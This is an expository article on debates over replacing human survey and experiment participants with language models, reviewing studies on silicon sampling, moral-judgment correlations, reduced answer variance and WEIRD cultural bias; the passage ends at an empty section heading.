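# Suhaib Abdurahman's critique of replacing human research participants with language models

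## The proposal to use language models as research participants

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text that produces new text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Since about 2022, some psychologists and political scientists have given these models questions they would normally ask people and treated the output as a substitute for human answers. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models should not replace human participants. They gave four reasons. The models are trained mostly on text by people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Their answers vary too little, and their answers to different questions are not related to each other in the way human answers are. Relying on the models too readily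 could also give researchers an illusion of understanding. Abdurahman and colleagues called the hurried and unjustified use of language models in psychology "GPTology". They did not object to studying the models or to using them alongside research on people.

Suhaib Abdurahman is listed first among the paper's nine authors, who state that he and Mohammad Atari, the corresponding author, contributed equally. Much of the paper falls outside this dispute because it is about using models to analyze text, for example to find moral language in social media posts.

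Abdurahman is a social psychologist who first trained as a process engineer, according to his *About Me* page. Before writing his critique, he helped build systems that predict how people will answer questionnaires. In *Predicting Responses to Psychological Questionnaires from Participants’ Social Media Posts*, Vu, Abdurahman and colleagues (2020) studied 1,000 Facebook users who had answered 100 personality questions, and predicted each answer from the user's posts and the wording of the question. When both the person and the question were new to the system, predictions correlated with the real answers at only about .2. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Personality Assessment*, Abdurahman, Vu and colleagues (2023) instead used a person's ratings of some items to predict that person's ratings of others. Their models did as well as human judges who had a financial incentive to predict correctly,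 and they suggested testing new items on the trained models "instead of human participants". But those models had learned from recorded answers by the same people whose answers they predicted. In the practice that Abdurahman criticized a year later, researchers usually write a prompt without training a model.

### How a model answers a survey question

A language model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next in a text. To get a survey answer, a researcher writes a text that stops where the answer should begin, such as a moral scenario followed by a five-point scale and the words "My rating is". Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of .7, "5" a probability of .2 and "3" a probability of .1. The researcher can record those probabilities or have the program use them to draw one option at random, in which case about seven in ten draws will be a 4. A setting called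 temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most probable option. At a temperature of zero, it returns 4 every time.

A persona prompt adds a description of the person who is supposed to be answering, such as an age, a country or a party. The description shifts the probabilities but changes nothing else about the model. They shift because text that follows "I am a strong Republican" tends to differ from text that follows "I am a strong Democrat". So the method works only if the model learned from its training text how people of that description really answer, rather than how other people write about them. Most early work described personas by demographic categories. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a later methodological guide, offers ways to build them on psychological characteristics as well.

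### Silicon samples of American voters

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), which a political science journal published in 2023, Argyle, Busby and colleagues turned persona prompts into a sampling method, using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They thought GPT-3 had many biases, both for and against any given group, whereas most discussions treat bias as a single property of a model. They also thought a suitable description could bring out the biases of a particular kind of person. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a suitably prompted model reproduces the attitude patterns of real groups.

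The method simulates a real survey one respondent at a time to produce a silicon sample, a set of model answers used in place of answers from a sample of people. For their study of voting, the researchers took people from the American National Election Studies, a major survey of US voters, and turned each person's recorded traits into a short first-person backstory. It included the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether they discussed politics, plus (except in 2020) their home state and feelings about the flag, but not their vote. The text ended with a phrase like "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers added up the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name and its variants. They counted a Republican probability above .5 as a Republican vote.

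The real backstories are there to correct for the internet, whose users are not a fair sample of voters. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall chance of a vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backstories. Left to itself, GPT-3 supplies a P(B) that reflects whoever wrote its training text. Argyle and colleagues swap in the P(B) of the survey. This fixes the mix of people but leaves P(V | B) alone, the chance that someone with a given backstory votes a given way, and the authors say that the method works only as long as GPT-3 models that part well.

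Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether it does. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). Readers should also be able to infer from the answers what sort of person the backstory described (backward continuity). The answers should follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content (forward continuity). Ideas, demographics and behavior should be related to one another as they are in human data (pattern correspondence). Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, but asked for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

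The tests with human readers used an older survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and Democrats. GPT-3 produced matching lists from the backstories of 2,107 respondents, and 2,873 people hired online evaluated both sets without knowing which lists were GPT-3's. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They guessed the list-writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, both above the 33% expected by chance.

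The voting results were stronger:

| Election | Republican vote, survey | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Correlation, all respondents | Same vote, all respondents | Correlation, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | .404 | .391 | .90 | 85% | .31 |
| 2016 | .477 | .432 | .92 | 87% | .41 |
| 2020 | .412 | .472 | .94 | 89% | .02 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, a type made for comparing two yes-or-no variables. The 2020 correlation of .94 is impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have memorized reporting on that election. But while the correlation rose over the three elections, the error in the overall Republican vote grew from about one percentage point to six, which is a large error for a poll.

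Every full backstory included the respondent's party and ideology, and the vote of someone described as a strong Republican is easy to predict. GPT-3 matched the real vote of strong partisans 97% of the time in all three years, but in 2020 it matched the vote of people with no party leaning only 53% of the time, close to a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find such voters hard to predict, because they are conflicted about both parties and less interested in politics. They also reran the 2016 test without party and ideology, and the remaining details together still predicted votes better than any single one of them did. GPT-3's accuracy therefore didn't depend entirely on knowing the respondent's party, though it probably depended on it heavily.

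Their most demanding test was a mock interview. The prompt contained a respondent's real answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey, and GPT-3 filled in the twelfth. The researchers repeated this for each question, then compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the human and generated data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The average difference was −0.026. Positive and negative differences can cancel out in this average, but Argyle and colleagues also report that pairs of answers generally had similarly strong or weak associations in both datasets.

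They expected the overall distributions to agree, but did not expect each silicon subject to match the individual it was based on. Most of the uses they suggested come before any human study, such as trying out question wordings, choosing measures, and looking for relationships worth testing. They had spent $29 on GPT-3 fees for the word-list study. They also wrote that such models could serve "prior to or in the absence of human data", and using them in the absence of human data is a much bigger proposal than using them before it is collected.

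### Moral judgments and the .95 correlation

In July 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues addressed the broader question directly in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They took 464 short moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. Using a prompt that included 16 other scenarios as examples of the task, they had GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) rate each of the 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at .95 with people's average ratings. The researchers had expected a much lower correlation, since morality is often considered especially hard for language models, and they ran checks to make sure that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorized the scenarios.

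In a subset of the data, the correlation stayed above .93 for both genders and across age groups. This may show that the groups agreed with each other, rather than that the model can stand in for different kinds of people. If Dillion and colleagues compared one set of model ratings with every group, as their description suggests, then any two groups that each correlate above .93 with that set must correlate above .73 with each other.

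Dillion and colleagues were more cautious than their paper's title suggests. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral scenarios may be unusually easy because judgments of them depend so much on visible features: an intentional act, damage, and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5's ratings diverged from people's where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model's ratings did not reflect that condemnation. It also rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues added that models are ill-suited to studies of behavior such as littering or gestures, that they best approximate Western English speakers, and that most fail to capture Americans over 65 or the highly religious. They wrote that any one model can act as only a single participant, and that researchers should adjust their prior beliefs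 only slightly in response to its output.

Whatever the choice of scenarios, the .95 correlation shows only that the two sets of ratings tend to rise and fall together, not that they are equal. If people rate three acts 1, 2 and 3 on average and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, because subtracting each set's mean leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both. Yet every model rating is two points too high. If 1 means very immoral and 3 means neutral, people thought the first two acts wrong and the third neutral, while the model rated the first neutral and the other two good. A researcher who only wants to rank the acts would get the right order, but one who wants to know whether people disapprove of them would get the wrong answer.

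Real ratings show a version of this. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) announced a study led by Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied some of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios. Grizzard's team compared the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with those of text-davinci-003 and of GPT-4o, a later model. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

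The team also found that one model used only 9 different scores across the 60 situations and the other model used 16, while the human data contained 57 different values. Part of this gap arises because the human values are averages over many people, which seldom coincide exactly, whereas one person using a nine-point scale can give at most nine different scores. Still, identical scores for situations that people distinguish are useless to anyone studying the distinction. Both models were already old in January 2026, so the count of 52 is weak evidence about current systems, but the arithmetic about correlations applies to any system.

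A model's correlation with human judgments should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* scored statements by how far people treat them as common sense. Across repeated random splits of its 2,046 human participants, the two halves' scores correlated at .60. The best models reached .41 to .43, well short of .60, which is a fairer benchmark than a perfect 1. By the same reasoning, the .95 correlation on moral scenarios means less if two groups of people would agree almost completely on those scenarios, which seems likely when the set includes both petty rudeness and rescues.

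### Are human participants indispensable?

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied to Dillion and colleagues within months, in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They first argued that none of the three uses Dillion and colleagues had proposed would replace participants. Generating hypotheses never involved participants. Piloting survey items requires finding out where people misread a question, and a program that excels at processing text will not misread it in the same places. Models can corroborate human data only if someone has collected it. This part of the reply seems right, and Dillion and colleagues themselves wrote that models would probably never fully replace people.

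Harding and colleagues offer a thought experiment against the stronger idea. In it, a model produces a surprising judgment about a scenario for which no human data exist. People might make the same judgment, or the model might be responding to an odd feature of the prompt, or the scenario might be unlike anything in its training. They hold that nobody can assess the output without going back to human participants.

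That objection is too strong as stated. If human studies had confirmed ninety of a model's hundred past surprising judgments, the next one would deserve some belief before anyone ran a study, much as people trust a thermometer that gives an unexpected reading. The objection still holds in part, because the earlier scenarios have to resemble the new one, and researchers tend to look for scenarios that don't.

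Harding and colleagues accept that model output can justify a small change in belief. They deny that this makes it experimental data, since plenty of useful information doesn't qualify as scientific evidence. That is reasonable, but they give no rule for how reliable a source must be to qualify. Argyle and colleagues also declined to set thresholds, so neither side had said how accurate the models would need to be.

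Their last argument is that even a far better model would only reflect past opinion, while moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes on LGBT issues did in the 2000s. The 2020 voting result is weak evidence against this, since GPT-3's estimates tracked voting in an election held after its training text ended. But party loyalty changes slowly, and GPT-3's estimate of the overall vote was least accurate that year. Newer models also depend on people. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), the developers of Centaur, a model built to reproduce human behavior, trained it on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

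All this makes a good case that psychology will always need human participants, but not that every study needs them. A laboratory could check its model against a fresh human sample each year and run nineteen out of twenty studies on the model alone. It would then account for changing opinion while still replacing most of its participants. Harding and colleagues conclude that models are unlikely to supplant people "in any significant way", but the argument from changing opinion is not enough to support that conclusion.

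### Averages, spread and replacement

Much of the debate merges three separate claims: that a model can match a group's average answer, that it can match the spread of answers in a population, and that it can replace people in research. If half of a population rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 5, a model that returns 3 every time matches the average but no individual's answer. A model with the right proportion of 1s and 5s could still assign them to the wrong kinds of people, or fail to change its answers when an experimenter alters the scenario in a way that would change people's answers. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes the mistake of treating a model as the average human from the mistake of substituting its data for human evidence.

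Dillion and colleagues had data only on averages, and wrote that models approximate averages better than they capture variation. Argyle and colleagues wanted to capture the spread of answers across and within groups. But their main voting comparison turned each probability into a definite vote, so a simulated voter with a .51 chance of choosing Trump counted the same as one with a .99 chance.

Abdurahman and colleagues reject replacing human participants with language models, largely on the grounds that GPT-3.5's answers varied far less than people's. They quote Dillion and colleagues as saying that silicon sampling lets researchers simulate a diverse population, and call this premature. The quotation omits the rest of the sentence, which warns that mismatches with specific groups can persist. Elsewhere, Abdurahman and colleagues credit Dillion and colleagues with acknowledging such limits,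 and cite them in support of using models to supplement human research. The two papers hardly disagree about the spread of answers. Dillion and colleagues relied on other people's work for the point that models understate how much people vary, and Abdurahman and colleagues measured this themselves.

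## How little GPT-3.5's answers varied on psychological questionnaires

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) had found the same low variation a year earlier, in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, while testing whether GPT-3.5 would reproduce known findings in psychology. For comparison, they used Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated 28 published studies with new participants. Half of those studies didn't suit a text-only model because they needed, for example, pictures, handwriting or comparisons between countries. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the other fourteen about 1,000 times each, at the default temperature of 1.

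Six of the fourteen left them with an analysis they couldn't run, because GPT-3.5 returned practically the same answer every time to a question that the analysis depended on. They named this the "correct answer" effect: the output looked as though the question had a correct answer, when it was about something like politics or moral philosophy. They counted any answer that GPT-3.5 gave on at least 99% of runs, and admitted that this threshold was arbitrary. Then they reversed the order of the answer options and ran the questions again. They found nine such answers, including these seven:

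| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes self as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
| Prefers kissing a favorite movie star to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is impermissible | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| Would let a supermarket use footage of them in a commercial | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
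| Would go to a distant store for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| A chairman deserves the most praise for a helpful side effect | 1% | over 99% | 4% |

On the political question, GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" on 99.6% of runs when that option came last, and "strongly liberal" on 99.3% when the order was reversed, which makes it hard to interpret either answer as a political view. But six of the nine answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, by a looser standard of 90%, so a tendency to pick the last option explains only some of the uniformity.

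In the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyze, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings (37.5%), and the human participants in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four. But GPT-3.5's effects could be much larger. In one study, people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. Psychologists often measure such an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The effect had a d of 0.78 among people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5's answers. If the difference in means were the same in both, GPT-3.5's standard deviation would be about one-twelfth of the human one. A psychologist who used the simulation to plan a study would conclude that two or three participants per group were enough, when an effect of 0.78 needs more than 25.

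### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Peter Park was also an author of the 2024 critique, in which Abdurahman and colleagues tried to measure the missing variation. They gave GPT-3.5 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) 1,000 times. In this survey, people rate six statements on a five-point scale for each of six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). Atari and others published it only in 2023, so GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have seen its exact statements in training. The human answers came from 19 populations around the world.

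The variance of GPT-3.5's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, depending on the moral concern, even at the settings that produced the most varied output. Variance exaggerates the gap a little because it averages squared distances from the mean. GPT-3.5's standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller, so if people's scores on a concern had a standard deviation of one point, GPT-3.5's would be roughly a tenth of a point.

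Some of this gap comes from the choice of comparison. People from 19 populations differ more than people from one, and there is little reason to expect a single unvaried prompt to reproduce differences between countries. If a fifth of the human variance lay between populations (an invented figure), the ratio within a typical population would fall from 43 to about 34, which is still very large.

Abdurahman and colleagues found the same pattern with six other questionnaires, on personality, need for closure, need for cognition, right-wing authoritarianism, empathizing and systemizing, and rational versus experiential thinking. The human samples ranged from 315 to 3,924 people and together came from more than 43 countries. A much smaller open model built on Meta's LLaMA answered self-report questionnaires similarly, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's model.

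### Why a thousand runs resemble one person

Their main argument about variance starts from where a model's probabilities come from. The model computes a raw score z_i for each possible next fragment i, and the program converts the scores:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is the temperature. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all the fragments k that could come next makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of two fragments' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so temperature only stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores. If "4" is eight times as likely as "5" at a temperature of 1, it is 64 times as likely at 0.5 and 2.8 times as likely at 2.

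At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, so running one prompt 1,000 times recovers only those probabilities. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that the spread across runs indicates the model's confidence in its answer, and they compare the procedure to asking the same participant the same question repeatedly. Psychologists, however, usually want to know how participants differ from each other.

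An invented five-point item shows how large the effect can get:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | .01 | .02 | .07 | .80 | .10 | 3.96 | 0.34 |
| Shares of people | .10 | .15 | .20 | .30 | .25 | 3.45 | 1.65 |

The variance of people's answers to a single item is about five times the model's, far below the ratio of 43. But a score for loyalty or care averages six items. Suppose people's answers to those items correlate at .4, because someone who values loyalty tends to agree with all the loyalty statements. People's variance of 1.65 then splits into 0.66 (.4 × 1.65) from stable differences between people and 0.99 from whatever is specific to an item or a moment. Averaging six items cuts the 0.99 to a sixth, or 0.165, but leaves the 0.66 unchanged, so people's average scores have a variance of about 0.82. If the model's six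 answers are independent of each other, averaging cuts its entire variance of 0.34 to a sixth, or 0.056, and the ratio rises from about 5 to about 15.

Averaging k items that correlate at ρ in people but are uncorrelated in the model multiplies the ratio of human to model variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which is 3 in this example. With the same human numbers and independent model answers, a ratio of 43 requires a model that gives one answer on about 87% of runs and a neighboring answer on the rest, and a ratio of 121 requires one that gives the same answer on about 96% of runs. Neither is surprising given Park and colleagues' results.

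Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. As T grows without limit, all five options become equally likely and the variance of a single item rises to 2, which is more than people's 1.65. But the average of six such random answers has a variance of only 0.33, compared with 0.82 for people. Random answers largely cancel out when averaged, whereas a person's convictions tend to shift their answers to different items in the same direction.

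The comparison with a single participant fits GPT-3.5 well, but it need not fit every language model. If a model had learned exactly how a randomly chosen person answers the invented item, its probabilities would be .10, .15, .20, .30 and .25, and repeated runs would have the human variance even without personas. The argument from sampling therefore can't show by itself that repeated runs vary too little. Researchers had to measure the variation, and they found most of it missing from GPT-3.5's answers.

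### Correlations between moral concerns

A nomological network is the pattern of correlations that a theory expects between psychological measures. Dillion and colleagues had suggested checking whether a model's answers fit such a network. Abdurahman and colleagues did this for the six moral concerns, using answers from 3,902 people and the 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5. They compared the ordinary correlations and the partial correlations, which relate two concerns while holding the other four constant. They judged the human and GPT-3.5 networks substantially different, though they showed this in diagrams and gave no overall figure for the size of the difference.

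They present this as a separate reason not to replace people, but it and the low variance may largely be the same reason. Scores for loyalty and authority correlate in a human sample because some people score high on both and others score low on both. Repeated draws from one prompt don't contain these differences between people. If a researcher sends each item to the model in a separate request, nothing connects the loyalty answer in run 17 with the authority answer in run 17, so the expected correlation is zero whatever the model has learned about morality.

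Sending the whole questionnaire in one request changes this, because the model's early answers become part of the text it continues. In Park and colleagues' political study, runs in which GPT-3.5 had described itself as liberal went on to give moral answers somewhat closer to those of human liberals than the "conservative" runs did, although both sets were closer to human conservatives overall. A very good model could show a much stronger effect. It could roughly infer from the first three or four answers what sort of person was responding, and answer the rest as that person would. The answers from a thousand runs could then vary about as much as those of a thousand different people.

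Abdurahman and colleagues write in their article only that they "designed a prompt", but they count 1,000 queries for 1,000 rounds of the questionnaire, which suggests that each query contained all the items. If so, GPT-3.5 could have produced humanlike correlations and didn't, which is a more serious failure than if they had sent the items separately. But the low variance would still make the correlations unreliable. If 990 runs have identical scores and the other ten are a point lower on both loyalty and purity, those two concerns correlate perfectly because of just ten runs.

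The human side of the comparison is also a problem, because it combines 19 populations into one network. The developers of the MFQ-2 had reported that the network of moral concerns varies across cultures, so a model that perfectly reproduced one country's network could still fail to match the combined one.

### Do personas bring the variation back?

Argyle and colleagues could fairly object to the MFQ-2 experiment, because their method gives the model a different backstory for each simulated respondent. The total variance of the answers is then the average variance within a persona plus the variance between the personas' mean answers. Repeating one prompt fixes the variance between personas at zero.

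Abdurahman and colleagues don't mention personas when they describe the experiment. They say it shows that "simple prompting strategies" fail, and they compare it to questioning one participant repeatedly, a comparison that makes sense only if the prompt was fixed. The experiment is therefore good evidence against running one prompt many times, which they describe as a common strategy in the social sciences. It doesn't test Argyle's method, so they have to rely on other researchers' studies of demographic prompts to support their broader claim that silicon sampling fails to mimic a diverse population.

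Park and colleagues tried personas on one question. They described GPT-3.5 as a person with random traits, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, and asked again about pushing the man in front of the trolley. All 982 usable answers were that it was impermissible. This suggests that personas may not make the answers vary more, but 83% of people give the same answer, so there was little disagreement to reproduce.

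Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, ran a much better test with newer models, GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They took two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on abortion and unauthorized immigration, issues on which Americans disagree. They wrote 395 personas, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion in the data. They calculated the models' probabilities for each option directly instead of sampling answers, so the temperature setting couldn't affect the result.

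For each persona, the researchers computed how much of the probability fell outside the most popular answer. In the survey, 40% of the groups on abortion and 30% on immigration had less than 5% of their answers outside the most popular one. With GPT-4, this was true of 80% of personas on abortion and nearly all on immigration. The largest Llama model gave about the same results. The two smaller Llama models were close to the human figure on abortion, but the middle-sized one was again almost completely uniform on immigration.

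The human figures are probably too high, which makes GPT-4 look better than it should. The 395 groups average about 16 people each, from a total of about 6,500, but many are far smaller, and a group of one always shows complete agreement. On abortion, two random draws from the same group's answers match 70% of the time if every group counts equally, but only 44% if groups are weighted by their share of the population.

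More detailed personas made GPT-4's answers vary more from persona to persona, but also made them less accurate. With no persona, or with only sex, race and education, its most common answer was that abortion should always be a personal choice, which half of the survey's respondents had chosen. When Li and colleagues added religion, its most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had chosen that answer. Variation that comes from exaggerating what religious people think doesn't help researchers.

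To explain the uniformity, Li and colleagues propose that training rewards a model for giving the most common answer. Suppose a share p of people hold one of two views, and the model answers with that view with probability q. The chance of matching a random person is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If a share p of people hold a view and the model gives that view with probability q, the chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen person's rises with q at the rate 2p − 1. So whenever p is above one half, the model matches the most people by giving the majority view every time. With a 60/40 split, always giving the majority view matches 60% of people, while reproducing the split matches only 52% on average.

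The algebra is right, but it applies to training that treats each answer as either right or wrong. In ordinary next-word training, developers score a model by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next, so a model scores best by reproducing the real proportions. For the 60/40 split, a model that puts 60% on the majority view averages −0.67, while one that puts 99% on it averages a much worse −1.85. Next-word training should therefore discourage this kind of overconfidence. The hypothesis makes more sense for the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, when developers push it toward answers that people prefer. Li and colleagues point out that some early studies used models without that later training. This could partly explain why Argyle and colleagues had more success with GPT-3, though the experiment with GPT-4 and Llama doesn't test this.

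### GPT-5.4 in Singapore

Models newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They wrote a persona for each of 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, using fourteen traits that included age, job, religion, ethnicity, home language and parents' education. GPT-5.4 then answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times for each persona, at a temperature of 1.

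GPT-5.4's average answers were off by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation, which Lam and colleagues regard as moderately good. It matched the spread of human answers much less well. Its standard deviation was smaller than people's on every question and averaged only 24% of the human one. On eight questions, its answers didn't vary at all. Asked on a scale from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is to claim government benefits without being entitled to them, Singaporeans averaged 2.51 with a standard deviation of 2.20, while the simulated Singaporeans all answered 1. GPT-5.4 came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, where its standard deviation was 70% of the human one and its variance about half.

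A standard deviation at 24% of the human level corresponds to a variance about 17 times smaller. The MFQ-2 ratios were larger, at 43 to 121, but they are for averages of several questions, while Lam and colleagues compared single questions. Under the assumptions of the invented example, the MFQ-2 ratios would be about 14 to 40 on single questions. The comparison is very rough because the questions and the people were different, but GPT-5.4's answers with 2,012 detailed personas seem to have varied about as little, relative to people's, as GPT-3.5's did with probably no personas.

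Lam and colleagues also compared sending questions in small batches with sending them all at once. The spread of answers was almost the same, at 24% of the human standard deviation for small batches and 23% for a single request. But the single request better reproduced the relationships between answers. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the survey and in the simulation, then correlated the two sets of associations. On immigration, the correlation was .28 with small batches and .42 with a single request, and on ethics it was .57 and .69. A fresh resample of the human data scored above .99. This fits the idea that a model's earlier answers make its later ones somewhat more consistent, though not nearly enough to match a human population.

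Unlike Argyle and colleagues, neither Li and colleagues nor Lam and colleagues included party or ideology in their personas. Adding them would probably make answers vary more between personas, at least on political questions. It wouldn't fix a model that gives almost the same answer every time it is given the same persona, because real people who share a party, a religion and a level of education still disagree about abortion. A researcher could keep adding opinions to the persona until people who matched it rarely disagreed, but would first have to collect those opinions from people.

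## Differences between countries and groups, and the effect of prompt wording

Even a model that reproduced the full spread of human answers could represent the wrong population. Psychologists already have this problem, since most of their human participants have lived in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, and many have been North American undergraduates. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan introduced the acronym in 2010 to push their colleagues to recruit more widely, because WEIRD people are unusual by world standards. They are more individualistic, for example, and less respectful of authority. Abdurahman and colleagues call replacing participants with language models "a step backward" because the models learn mostly from English text written by WEIRD people. A psychologist who replaced American students with GPT would still have a WEIRD sample, and replacing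 Ethiopian villagers with it would lose a rare non-WEIRD one.

### Which people GPT resembled

The critique's main evidence comes from *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues. Three of that paper's five authors also worked on the critique. The paper uses the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics, trust and other topics with representative samples of adults. The data came from 94,278 people in 65 nations, surveyed between 2017 and 2022. Atari, Xue and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and compared this one set of answers with every nation's on 262 variables.

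For each nation, Atari and colleagues correlated people's average answers with GPT's across all the variables. They then compared these similarity scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The correlation was −.70, so GPT tended to resemble people less the further their culture was from the American one. Similarity correlated even more strongly with national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, at .85 for each. When they grouped nations by their answers, GPT's nearest neighbors were the United States and Uruguay. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

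The correlation of −.70 measures how consistently similarity to GPT falls with distance from the United States, not the size of the drop. If similarity fell in a straight line from .80 in the United States to .78 in the most distant nation, the correlation would be −1 despite the tiny difference. GPT was also an outlier on some dimensions of the data, so being closest to Americans did not make it a good match for them.

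Atari and colleagues found the same tendency in a test of thinking style. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD people are more likely to pair by category. Over 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, rather than family and social roles, even though most people in the world aren't WEIRD.

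Abdurahman and colleagues made their own comparisons of ChatGPT with people grouped by politics, sex and age. On a personality questionnaire, ChatGPT was more agreeable than liberals (d = 0.23), moderates (0.29) and conservatives (0.40). On a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, it scored lower than men (0.44) and 18-to-24-year-olds (0.49), but higher than liberals (0.23). These differences are modest, but ChatGPT's default answers on agreeableness were further from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other (about 0.17, by subtraction). A defender of silicon samples would say that researchers shouldn't use the default answers, and should prompt the model to answer as a conservative if they want a conservative's answers.

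### Asking for an American or a Korean

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and others, 2023) compared five OpenAI models' answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. Without a persona, all five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling GPT-4 and its successors which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the survey data for 71–81% of countries and territories.

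The most favorable test for personas came from Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*. In August 2023, they had GPT-4 play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire 1,000 times per condition. Earlier studies had found that Koreans score lower than Americans on all five traits the questionnaire measures. GPT-4 reproduced all five differences when the American persona answered in English and the Korean one in Korean.

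The simulated scores were also higher than people's, by an average of 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans on a scale from 2 to 14. They varied much less, with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.9 for people. Niszczota and colleagues recommend the method for preliminary tests but say models should not replace participants.

Their published averages give the following gaps, in points, between Americans and Koreans:

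| Trait | People | GPT-4, each persona in its own language | GPT-4, both in English | GPT-4, both in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Matching the direction of all five differences is weak evidence of GPT-4's accuracy, because all five go the same way. A model that gave Koreans lower scores on everything would do equally well. The sizes of the differences are a harder test, and GPT-4's gaps were on average about half the human ones. Cohen's d obscures this because it divides the gap by the spread of scores, and GPT-4's scores varied very little. For conscientiousness, d was 0.56 among people and 1.10 in the simulation, even though the gap in points was smaller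 in the simulation.

Much of the apparent cultural difference also came from the language of the questionnaire. When both personas answered in English, the gap in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 to 0.14. Extraversion, the trait on which real Americans and Koreans differ least, then showed the largest gap. GPT-4 may have picked up a stereotype of Koreans as reserved, though the experiment can't establish this. Switching languages isn't a general solution. When Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a multilingual model on civic and moral issues in several languages, its answers still matched survey data best for WEIRD countries.

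### Outsiders' descriptions of a group

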